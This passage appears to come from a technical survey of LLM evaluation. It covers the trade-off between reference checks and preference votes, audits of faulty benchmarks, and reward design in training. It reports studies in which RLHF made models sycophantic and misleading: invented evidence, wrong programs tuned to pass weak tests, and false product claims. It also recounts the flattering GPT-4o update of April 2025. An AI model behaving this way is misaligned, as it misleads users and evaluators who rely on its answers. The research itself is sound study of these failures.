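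Errors that preserve the order still make a ranking less precise. If the rates in the *Hybrid Reinforcement* comparison applied equally to every model, a 10-point difference in accuracy would appear as 6.8 points with verl's math_verify, but only about 1 point with math_reward. Telling apart two models that are each right about half the time would take roughly twice as many questions with math_verify as with a perfect check, and roughly 20 times as many with math_reward.

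For a single discriminative pair, false fails mostly produce ties. With the same 10% and 2% error rates, and independent errors on the two answers, the check would put the right answer ahead in 88% of pairs and give both answers the same verdict in nearly 12%. It would prefer the wrong answer in only 0.2% of pairs, when it failed the right answer and passed the wrong one.

The ranking is less reliable when the check's errors depend on how a model writes. Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly, but the check rejects 10% of those correct answers because of how they end. If there are no false passes, A scores 63%. Model B answers 65% correctly, always uses the expected form and scores 65%. B ranks first although it is five points less accurate. Any false-fail rate above about 7% for A would reverse the order.

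Such differences occur in practice. In *RSI Arena*, the MiniMax-trained model lost benchmark points because of missing final lines. Huang and colleagues found that one rule-based check accepted a smaller share of right answers from two stronger models than from two weaker ones. They attribute this to complex questions that only the stronger models could solve and whose answers were harder to match by rule. A check with this fault understates the lead of the best models and could eventually reverse it.

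Adding more questions doesn't remove such a bias, but researchers can inspect the rejected answers, find the rule that causes it and correct that rule for every model at once.

### When the reference itself is wrong

A check can extract, normalise and compare an answer perfectly and still return the wrong result because the reference is wrong. If the key for 17 × 24 mistakenly listed 398, the check would fail every model that gave the correct answer, 408, and pass any model that answered 398. Three audits in 2026 found that faults in references or tests were common even in prominent benchmarks.

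OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, carried out two of the three audits. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) covers part of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. Epoch AI, a research organisation, carried out the third audit on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that it runs, and recorded the corrections in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

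| Benchmark | Auditor | What the audit covered | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 138 of 500 tasks, which its o3 model didn't solve consistently | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI | 731 public tasks, with close review of 286 | 27.4% or 34.1% of the 731, depending on the reviewers |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | The full set of 350 problems | 42% of the 350 |

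FrontierMath problems require a definite answer, which a model submits as a short Python function. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced an AI-assisted review, which flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems before people reviewed them thoroughly. Epoch AI later corrected 135 problems and removed another 12.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two earlier corrections that show why it matters where a fault lies. In one problem, the grading program was wrong, so Epoch AI could regrade its existing answers. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, so Epoch AI had to rerun the leading models, which had answered a different question from the one intended.

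The FrontierMath errors seem to have lowered scores without changing the order much. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's blog post, reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections while rankings stayed broadly the same. This is weak evidence, but the noise formula predicts the same result if the errors affected all models about equally. For example, if the answer key were wrong on 20% of questions and no model ever matched a wrong key, a model equally accurate on correctly and incorrectly keyed questions would score 80% of its true accuracy.

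In SWE-bench Verified, the reference is a set of tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own fix. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to change how the code-checking tool pylint reads type hints. Its tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned, so correct solutions without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, a task from the algebra library SymPy described one bug, but its tests also required fixes for two others.

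The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, and faulty tests are one cause of failure. That figure amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. Given this choice of tasks, the audit also wasn't designed to find wrong solutions that pass the tests.

These faults probably affected models unequally. A model that had seen the original fix in its training data could supply the unstated function name and pass, while a model that wrote an equally good fix without that memory would fail. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't specify.

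OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, while a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. The two groups disagreed most about tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Neither group examined the 445 tasks the filter passed, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

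An outside estimate is useful because OpenAI has an interest in how these benchmarks measure its own models. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the entire benchmark that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguous descriptions or overly narrow tests. OpenAI's estimate was higher, at about 30%, but it also counted tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

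## Correcting a ranking with reference checks

Once a reference check has marked every answer, an evaluator still has to decide how much weight to give the votes. The options range from settling every comparison by the check alone to settling every comparison by the votes and using the check only to measure their bias.

### Why pass/fail verdicts can't form a cycle

Suppose every model answers the same N prompts. On each prompt, a model that passes beats one that fails, and two passes or two fails count as a tie. Let x_At be 1 if model A passes prompt t and 0 if it fails. A's result against B on that prompt (1 for a win, 0 for a tie, −1 for a loss) is then x_At − x_Bt. Adding up the results gives A's wins minus its losses:

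M_AB = Σ_t (x_At − x_Bt) = N(a_A − a_B),

where a_A is the share of prompts that A passes. The net margin between two models is the number of prompts times their difference in accuracy, as measured by the check. Round a loop, the accuracies cancel:

M_AB + M_BC + M_CA = N[(a_A − a_B) + (a_B − a_C) + (a_C − a_A)] = 0.

In a cycle all three margins would be positive, so they couldn't add up to zero. The same cancellation rules out longer cycles.

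Social choice theorists know this fact in another form. *A counter example to the theorems of social preference transitivity* (2022) lists conditions, published by Inada in 1969, any one of which makes majority preferences consistent. One condition, which works for any number of voters, is that every voter sorts the options into only two classes. If we treat each prompt as a voter and each pass as an approval, ranking by accuracy is the same as approval voting, in which the candidate with the most approvals wins.

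A Bradley–Terry fit to these comparisons, with ties counted as half-wins, also ranks the models by accuracy, because it orders them by total wins when every pair has the same number of comparisons. Remeli and Hardt similarly find it unsurprising that a 2025 tournament method by Kelley and Wilson agrees with accuracy, because the method uses answer keys to decide each comparison.

The proof fails if different pairs of models get different prompts. Suppose A can only write code, B can only translate and C can only tell stories. If A beats B on code, B beats C on translation and C beats A on stories, the verdicts form a cycle although each is correct. Assigning prompts to pairs at random prevents such cycles, except those that arise by chance. The proof also covers only the check's verdicts, which may be wrong. A check that rejects one model's right answers more often than another's still gives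 a consistent ranking, but that ranking may be wrong.

### When graded scores bring cycles back

Cycles can return if a check gives marks but the evaluator records only which model scored higher. Suppose three models receive these marks on three prompts.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

A scores higher than B on prompts 1 and 3, B scores higher than C on prompts 1 and 2, and C scores higher than A on prompts 2 and 3. Each model beats the next by two prompts to one, which is Condorcet's cycle with prompts in place of voters. All three models have the same total score.

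The cycle appears because comparing only who scored higher treats a lead of two marks the same as a lead of one. With pass/fail verdicts, every lead is one mark, so this problem doesn't arise. An evaluator with graded scores, such as the share of unit tests each program passes, can avoid cycles by adding up the scores themselves or by setting a pass mark before comparing.

Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, show how much this can matter on real data. They compared pairs of classifiers, programs that label texts and give a confidence score for each label. The classifier whose output was closer to the correct label won each comparison. They fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results, then repeated the process with every output rounded to 0 or 1. The table gives the rank correlation between the fitted scores and accuracy.

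| Task | Classifiers | Graded outputs | Rounded outputs | Ties after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | 9 | −0.23 | 0.93 | 88% |
| Sentiment of reviews (SST-5) | 8 | 0.90 | 0.69 | about two-thirds |

On Jigsaw, some classifiers output only 0 or 1, so whenever they were right, they beat every classifier that was right with 95% confidence. Rounding removed this advantage. On SST-5, rounding made the ranking match accuracy less closely, which the proof would not predict if every pair had been compared on every example. But Levtsov and Ustalov drew a random sample of examples for each pair, and with so many ties, few comparisons were left to decide the order, so noise is a likely explanation. The Jigsaw result is also weaker because the correct labels weren't public. Levtsov and Ustalov used the classifiers' majority vote instead, so an error shared by most classifiers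 would count as correct.

Reducing scores to wins also hides rare but serious failures. When Levtsov and Ustalov added long random strings to 5% of text generators' outputs, two measures of average error put the damaged versions near the bottom, but the pairwise ranking hardly changed. Levtsov and Ustalov see some merit in this because it keeps promising models from being overlooked, but it is a drawback for anyone who needs to avoid occasional disastrous answers.

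### Overruling votes on discriminative pairs

Many evaluators will want to keep votes for what a check can't measure. The most direct way to combine the two is to overrule the vote whenever exactly one answer passes, and to let votes decide the rest. Let m be the number of prompts on which A and B both pass or both fail, and v the share of votes that A wins on those prompts. A's margin over B becomes

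M_AB = N(a_A − a_B) + m(2v − 1).

The part that comes from accuracy can't form a cycle, but the part that comes from votes can, and so can the sum.

Suppose models A, B and C pass 70, 60 and 50 of 100 prompts. Voters prefer C to B, C to A and B to A, each by 60 to 40, whether or not the answers are correct. The votes therefore rank the models C, B, A, the reverse of their accuracy. Between A and B, only A is right on 20 prompts and only B on 10. Between B and C, only B is right on 20 and only C on 10. Between A and C, only A is right on 30 and only C on 10. Overruling the votes on those prompts gives these results.

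| Pair | Wins decided by the check | Wins decided by votes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 20–10 | 28–42 | 48–52 |
| B against C | 20–10 | 28–42 | 48–52 |
| A against C | 30–10 | 24–36 | 54–46 |

The correction has turned a consistent but wrong order into a cycle in which B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. Yet total wins have risen from 80 to 102 for A, stayed at 100 for B, and fallen from 120 to 98 for C, so a Bradley–Terry fit would now put the models in the right order. An analyst who looked only for cycles would conclude that the correction had damaged the ranking.

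The correction produces the right order in this example partly by luck. If one score per model explained the votes, the other two results would imply that C beat A by about 69 to 31. Overruling would then leave C ahead of A by 51.5 to 48.5, and total wins would still rank the models C, B, A. The correction moves every margin towards the truth, but the remaining votes can outweigh it. B and A would swap places only if A won at least 43% of the votes on the prompts where correctness doesn't separate them.

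Those prompts were the majority in Remeli and Hardt's data, so the judge would still have decided most results even with overruling. The check can also wrongly reject one of two correct answers, which overrules a legitimate vote between them.

Direct tests of overruling human votes with reference checks are hard to find. Remeli and Hardt's results on discriminative pairs don't provide one, because the judge still decided each comparison. A good test would take votes on prompts with answer keys, fit one ranking with overruling and one without, and compare each with accuracy on separate prompts. Using the same prompts would be circular, because the check's verdicts would be used both to correct the ranking and to evaluate it.

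*Learning to Automate Chart Layout Configurations Using Crowdsourced Paired Comparison* (2021) describes a variant used to build training data for a program that lays out charts. A chart that broke a fixed rule, such as one against overlapping axis labels, automatically lost to a chart that didn't. The researchers discarded pairs in which both charts broke a rule and asked crowd workers to compare the charts in pairs where neither did. Three workers agreed on 45.6% of pairs, compared with 25% expected by chance, and the researchers kept only the unanimous choices.

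A similar idea works for chatbots, since asking which of two wrong answers is better is of little use. If two fails count as a tie and votes decide only between two passes, A and B in the example tie at 50 to 50, B beats C by 51 to 49, and A beats C by 56 to 44. This removes the cycle, and no majority contradicts the accuracies, although a stronger bias among voters could bring the wrong order back.

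### Using votes only to break ties

An evaluator can rank whole models by accuracy and use votes only to break ties in accuracy. In the example, this gives the order A, B, C regardless of how people vote. This method suits tasks where correctness matters far more than anything else.

The drawback is that a tiny difference in accuracy overrides any number of votes. If two models differ in correctness on 30 of 100 prompts, the standard error of their accuracy difference is about 5 percentage points, so a one-point lead is mostly noise. Yet under this rule, that lead would outweigh 10,000 votes for the other model.

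Treating small differences in accuracy as ties is an obvious remedy, but it can create cycles. Suppose A, B and C have accuracies of 70%, 69% and 68%, and differences of up to one point count as ties. Votes then decide between A and B and between B and C, while the two-point difference puts A ahead of C. If voters prefer B to A and C to B, the result is a cycle. Tversky's students produced cycles in the same way.

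Fixed bands avoid the problem as long as the votes inside each band are consistent. For example, all models with accuracies from 65% up to 70% could share a band, and votes would order them within it. But the boundaries are arbitrary, and a model at 69.9% would rank below one at 70.1% regardless of the votes.

### Anchoring the scale

Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so we can't tell from them whether the top-ranked answer is any good. The evaluator therefore includes anchors, which are items of known quality, in the comparisons and reads the other scores relative to theirs.

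Zhao and colleagues did this with their paintings. For anchors, they chose images from different levels of the 1–5 scale that the experts had rated with little disagreement, and they used 612 pairwise comparisons to determine the order. One version used Elo and another used an extension of Bradley–Terry that allows ties, and the two implied the same winner in 98.5% of pairs. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the choice of formula. But both versions used the same anchors and experts, so their agreement is little evidence that the scores are right.

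When a question has a right answer, an evaluator can detect bias by adding anchors, which are answers already known to be correct or wrong, to the comparisons. For 17 × 24, the anchors might be 408, which is correct, and 398, which is wrong. If 398 ends up with the higher score, voters are rewarding something other than correctness. To correct the ranking of the other answers, the evaluator also needs a model of the bias.

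Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, provide such a model for a related problem, in which a new chatbot has verdicts from LLM judges but no human votes yet. They assume that a judge's log-odds of preferring answer i to answer j are

c(θ_i − θ_j) + h(x_i, x_j).

Each θ is a chatbot's score with human voters, c is the judge's sensitivity to differences in that score, and h is the judge's bias towards features x, such as length. The method estimates c and h from older chatbots that both people and judges have compared, then uses these estimates to place the new chatbot on the human scale. On Chatbot Arena data, its errors were smaller than those of the competing methods tested. The paper also proves that extra judge verdicts can't remove the uncertainty in the human scores that fix the scale.

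Their target is what people prefer, but an evaluator could correct towards the truth instead by replacing the human scores with measured accuracy and the judge's verdicts with votes. This would keep the method's main assumption, that a new chatbot has no special appeal beyond the measured features. If a developer found a new way to please voters, the assumption would fail and the model would wrongly count that appeal as accuracy.

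The word "anchor" can also mean a common opponent that every model faces. Such an opponent sets a standard of quality only if someone has measured how good it is. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) shows that a good choice of opponent can improve rank correlations by up to 0.19. Even the best opponent tested produced ties on 39% of the samples, and the paper recommends avoiding comparisons against a common opponent where possible.

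### Weighting voters by their record

Another approach is to correct the electorate instead of the votes. The evaluator mixes in questions with known answers, measures how often each voter picks the right one, and gives a voter who is right with probability p the weight

w = ln[p/(1 − p)].

This rule underlies Young's comparison of two central bankers, whose weights would be 2.20 and 0.41. A voter who guesses gets zero weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts for the other side. Dropping voters who fall below a threshold is a cruder version of the same idea.

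Estimating a voter's weight reliably takes many test questions. A voter whose true rate is 60% has a 17% chance of getting at least eight of ten right, and would then receive more than three times the weight they deserve. Public leaderboards have very few judgments from each voter. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) started from Chatbot Arena data in which 13,383 people had made 33,481 comparisons, or about 2.5 each. Weighting is more practical with paid evaluators, who judge hundreds of pairs.

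Accuracy on one kind of question may also be a poor guide to accuracy on another. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) uses three sets of crowd comparisons with verifiable answers, in which 17%, 20% and 40% of the choices were wrong. If the same formula gave each set a single weight, the most accurate set would get almost four times the weight of the least accurate.

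The deeper limitation is that weighting votes helps only when voters differ. If everyone tends to fall for the same wrong answers, everyone gets the same weight and the majority stays wrong on those questions. The problem is worse when the method has no known answers. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) describes methods that infer each person's reliability from the comparisons and the features of the items. Such methods may rate someone as unreliable for avoiding a mistake that most people make.

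### Subtracting the bias measured on a checked sample

If checking every answer is too expensive, an evaluator can check a random sample, measure how far the votes are off and subtract the difference. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose an evaluator wants to know what share of comparisons A would win against B if correctness decided each one and ties counted as half. Let V_N be A's share in all N votes, V_n its share of the votes in a checked sample of n prompts, and Y_n its share according to the check on the same sample. The estimate is

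θ = V_N − (V_n − Y_n).

Say A wins 40% of 10,000 votes. On 500 prompts chosen at random, it wins 41% of the votes but 56% according to the check, so the votes understate its share by 15 points. Adding those 15 points to the original 40% gives a corrected estimate of 55%, which corresponds to a 10-point lead in accuracy.

The correction removes the bias on average, but it can add noise. In the three-model example, people vote without regard to correctness, so their votes carry no information about it. The corrected estimate for A and B would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, compared with 1.2 for the 500 checks alone. A weight λ on the votes solves this problem:

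θ = Y_n + λ(V_N − V_n).

Setting λ to 1 gives the formula above, and setting it to 0 ignores the votes. The analyst picks the λ that gives the smallest standard error, and in this case that λ is 0.

Even fairly good voters only modestly reduce the number of checks needed. If they choose the correct answer on 80% of discriminative pairs and choose at random on the rest, with A and B as accurate as before, the best λ is about 0.17. Unlimited votes would then reduce the checks needed for a given precision by only about 10%. If voters were always right on discriminative pairs, the reduction would be about 29%. Most of the variation in the votes comes from the 70% of prompts where A and B are both right or both wrong, and it only obscures the difference in accuracy.

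The existing tests use human votes as the truth, rather than reference checks, and treat an LLM judge's verdicts as the cheap, biased source. Chatzi and colleagues ranked 12 models using GPT-4's verdicts on 6,336 comparisons, and corrected the ranking with human votes on 990 of them. Their baseline used human votes on all 6,336, and they repeated the procedure 1,000 times. With GPT-4's verdicts alone, the most likely position differed from the baseline for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. After the correction, it differed for 3. Corrections based on GPT-4 and Claude 3 did better than the 990 human votes alone, but the one based on GPT-3.5 did not.

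Leaderboards that choose which models to compare as votes arrive need a further adjustment. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) weights each human vote by the inverse of the probability that the website would select that pair. The test used real answers from ten models, with a reward model in place of human voters. When most comparisons involved the top five models, the 90% intervals from a standard prediction-powered method almost never contained the true difference for at least one pair of models. With the adjustment, the intervals contained it at least 88% of the time for every pair. Average squared error was also 36% lower than with the simulated human votes alone, although the method recovered the exact order of all ten models in only 36% of trials, up from 29%.

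In a separate simulation by Sargent and colleagues, the savings from replacing expensive comparisons with a cheap judge depended heavily on the judge's quality. Costs fell by 53% when the judge was perfect, 14% when it was halfway between perfect and useless, and 0.2% when it was useless.

When the checks define the target, the checked prompts must represent all the others, and this is the hardest condition to meet. Prompts with answer keys are mostly about subjects such as mathematics and code. If voters favour long answers more strongly in essays than in arithmetic, subtracting the bias measured on arithmetic will undercorrect the votes on essays. For many essays, there is no correct verdict to estimate. The method is safest when every prompt could have a reference but the evaluator has the resources to write only some of them.

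### Reporting accuracy and preference separately

An evaluator can also publish both measurements unchanged, side by side. For the three models, the result would look like this.

| Model | Prompts passed | Average share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 60% |

Someone who needs correct answers would choose A, and someone who wants answers that people enjoy reading might choose C. A third column could give each model's share of votes among pairs in which both answers passed. That would measure presentation more cleanly, because neither model could make up for a wrong answer with good style.

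Two columns can also help when there are too few votes to separate the models. Sargent and colleagues cite an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard in which the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 29th. Many mathematical prompts have definite answers, so a reference check could probably distinguish some of those models with far fewer comparisons.

Keeping reference checks separate from preference votes preserves an independent standard. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) takes the opposite approach and builds benchmarks whose rankings reproduce target preferences. These benchmarks are useful for predicting which model people will like. But if the preferences favour confident mistakes, the new benchmark will tend to favour them too, and its agreement with the votes will no longer be evidence that either is right.

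A leaderboard that reports accuracy in a separate column no longer has a single ranking. Readers have to decide how many points of accuracy a pleasant style is worth, and many will probably look at only one column. The accuracy column is empty for prompts without a reference, so the leaderboard should also state what share of its prompts the check covers. Readers can work with two columns, but a training algorithm usually needs one number for each answer.

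## Combining checks and preferences in training

When voters overrate a kind of wrong answer, a leaderboard based on their votes ranks some models too high but doesn't change how they behave. Training an LLM on those votes makes it give that kind of answer more often. Developers can counter this by including reference checks in the reward, but some ways of combining checks with preferences still give the wrong answer a higher reward.

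### How training enlarges an error

RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting LLM. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the exact solution to this problem. If the starting LLM gives answer y with probability π_0(y), the trained one gives it with probability

π(y) = π_0(y) e^(βr(y)) / Z.

Here r is the reward, β is the training pressure (a higher β means a weaker penalty), and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting LLM answers 17 × 24 with 408 90% of the time and with 398 10% of the time, and the reward model scores 398 one point higher than 408.

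| Training pressure β | Share of answers that are 398 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 5 | 94% |

The reward model's error is one point in every row, but each unit of pressure multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 2.7. The risk is much lower for an LLM that almost never makes the mistake initially. If the probability of answering 398 started at 0.1%, it would reach only 2% at β = 3.

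Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect without any training. The LLM writes N answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The reward model will pick 398 whenever it appears if 398 always outscores 408. If the LLM gives 398 in 10% of its answers, best-of-N sampling would return it 34% of the time with four samples and 81% with sixteen.

Some reward model errors show up only under strong optimization pressure. Suppose every right answer scores 1, while 99% of wrong answers score 0 and the remaining 1% score 6. On average, right answers score far higher. If 10% of answers are wrong at the start, training at β = 0.5 reduces that share to 7%, but training at β = 1 raises it to 17%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the rare high scores. A developer who tested the reward model with only a mild training run would conclude that it worked.

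Shapira and colleagues measured one such bias, sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They added a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions, then had an LLM write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Because the LLM was told to agree or disagree, the 30% to 40% may not hold for answers it would write without those instructions, but the sampling test supports the predicted direction of the effect.

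A majority for agreement isn't always enough to cause this drift. If a Bradley–Terry reward model fits the votes exactly, the effect of mild optimization pressure depends on the average log-odds that voters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one. If voters prefer the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten but reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average is slightly negative, and training would reduce agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when people judge answers to their own prompts, as they do on Chatbot Arena, because a voter may share the mistake in the prompt.

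### Training that made mistakes more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) trained LLMs on two tasks with known answers, then asked people to judge whether the outputs were correct. In one task, the LLM read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to judge each output. In the other task, the LLM wrote a program, which people had ten minutes to judge and could run on their own test cases.

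The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. The table shows how often people approved wrong outputs, counting only questions the LLM got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
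| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. On the reading task, the trained LLM's invented evidence was more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers contained fewer contradictions. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained LLM and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

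The programming reward came from a very weak reference check. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people typically try two or three simple inputs, so they imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest of the benchmark's tests, which average 34 per problem. An automated check therefore doesn't prevent the problem if it misses the same mistakes people do. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, the LLMs became more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

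These LLMs were small and are now old, and the time limits were short. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in a simulated shop where an assistant advises customers who can see only the price of each product. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction, using an LLM to classify the model's claims.

| What the assistant knew about the requested feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
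|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The LLM's probabilities for multiple-choice answers about the same facts suggested that it could still tell which claims were true. It had mainly become less likely to report them. Llama-3-8B is an old model, and rewarding immediate satisfaction when customers can't check the product is close to a worst case. In the second stage of *RSI Arena*, ratings rose while benchmark progress hardly changed. This suggests that newer models can also gain votes without becoming more capable, though that stage didn't measure how misleading they were.

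### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar failure reached the public in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that their relative weights shape the result. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

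Changing the weights can reverse behaviour even when every signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point above flattery, and user feedback scores flattery 1.5 points above the correction. With weights of 70% and 30%, the correction leads by 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25 points, but with equal weights flattery leads by 0.25. Flattery scores higher whenever the primary signal's weight is below 60%.

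Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. The user trial wasn't an independent test of the new reward, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

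OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and also named changes to memory and fresher data as possible contributors. It didn't report results from training the model without the new signal, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

### Sending each prompt to the right reward

The most direct remedy is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses a reference check to reward correct answers. In a common version, the LLM writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer gets a reward c of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each fail as −0.25. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

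Many prompts have no answer to check against. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, therefore route each prompt to one of two rewards:

R = c if the answer can be checked, and R = r if the prompt is open-ended,

where r comes from a reward model. They apply this to models that work with both images and text. About three-quarters of their 21,192 training examples have checkable answers, such as geometry problems, while the others ask for things like image descriptions. They also add rewards for following the required format and penalties for wrong answers that are shorter than every right one in the group. They report an average improvement of 9.5% for their best small model, but this reflects the whole combination, so it doesn't show how much routing contributed.

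Routing checkable prompts to a reference check instead of the reward model prevents persuasive wrong answers from earning the higher reward. For example, a reward model might score a correct answer 0.2 and a persuasive wrong one 1.5. Training on those scores would favour the wrong answer, whereas the check gives the correct answer 1 and the wrong one 0.

Prompts that combine a checkable question with an open-ended request are hard to route. For "Explain 17 × 24 to a nine-year-old", the check doesn't cover the explanation, and the reward model's score may not reflect whether the product is correct. Routing also does not correct the reward model's biases on open-ended prompts, and habits learned there, such as sounding confident, may carry over to other prompts.

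The two rewards also need similar scales. If preference scores within a group differ by ten points while check results differ by one, open-ended prompts can dominate training. Dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation corrects this, but Gulhane and Indurthi avoid that step because it can give some prompts too much influence depending on their difficulty.

### Adding the two rewards

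Another design gives every checkable answer both rewards and adds them:

R = wc + r,

where w is the weight of a pass. With w = 1, the correct answer gets 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, which is still less than the wrong answer's 1.5. The weight has to exceed the difference between the preference scores, here 1.3, before training favours the correct answer.

Adding the check and preference scores has the advantage that style still counts. The clearer of two correct answers gets the higher reward, and scores differ even when every answer fails. But no fixed weight on the check is safe for every pair, because most reward models' scores have no upper limit. They can also rise a lot during training. In one run by Tao and colleagues that used only a reward model, the average score rose from below 5 to above 40. If the gap between the scores of persuasive wrong answers and plain right ones grows with the average,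 it can exceed a weight that was large enough at the start. A very large weight delays this but leaves preferences with little influence.

Tao and colleagues tested weighted sums of the check and the reward model's score, giving the check a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. A weight of 0.5 worked best, with an average accuracy of 58.7% on four mathematics benchmarks whose answers are easy to check. Training on the check alone reached 58.3%, so adding the reward model barely helped.

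Developers often add smaller rewards too. Ackermann and colleagues describe a common rule for mathematics that adds a reward for a correct answer to one for putting it in the expected format. When all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only because of format, so the model learns only about format from that group.

A penalty in the reward can counter a known bias. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty λ from the reward for answers that agree with a user's false belief, and derive the smallest λ that prevents training from increasing such agreement. In the 17 × 24 example, if the user had suggested 398, a penalty of 1 would cancel the reward model's error, and training would keep the share of 398 at its original 10% rather than reduce it. The method also requires a reliable way to detect that the belief is false and that the answer agrees with it, and the derivation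 hasn't yet been tested in practice.

### Counting preference only among answers that pass

A gate gives every failing answer zero and lets preferences distinguish only among those that pass. The simplest formula, R = cr, has a flaw. Preference scores have no natural zero, so a correct answer can have a score of −0.3, which is less than the zero given to a wrong one. A safer version converts the score to a number between 0 and 1 and adds it to the reward for passing:

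R = c[1 + 1/(1 + e^(−r))].

Every pass now earns more than 1 and every fail earns 0, however persuasive it is.

| Reward | Correct answer (preference 0.2) | Persuasive wrong answer (preference 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Sum, with 1 for a pass | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Sum, with 1.5 for a pass | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Gate | 1.55 | 0 |

The gate is only as reliable as its check. If the wrong answer passes, its reward is 1.82 and it again scores higher than the correct one. This is a serious risk with weak checks, such as the two simple tests that Wen and colleagues used, because the most persuasive of the faulty programs that pass would earn the highest reward among them. If a correct answer wrongly fails, it gets no reward, however clearly it is written.

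### Making preference pairs from passes and fails

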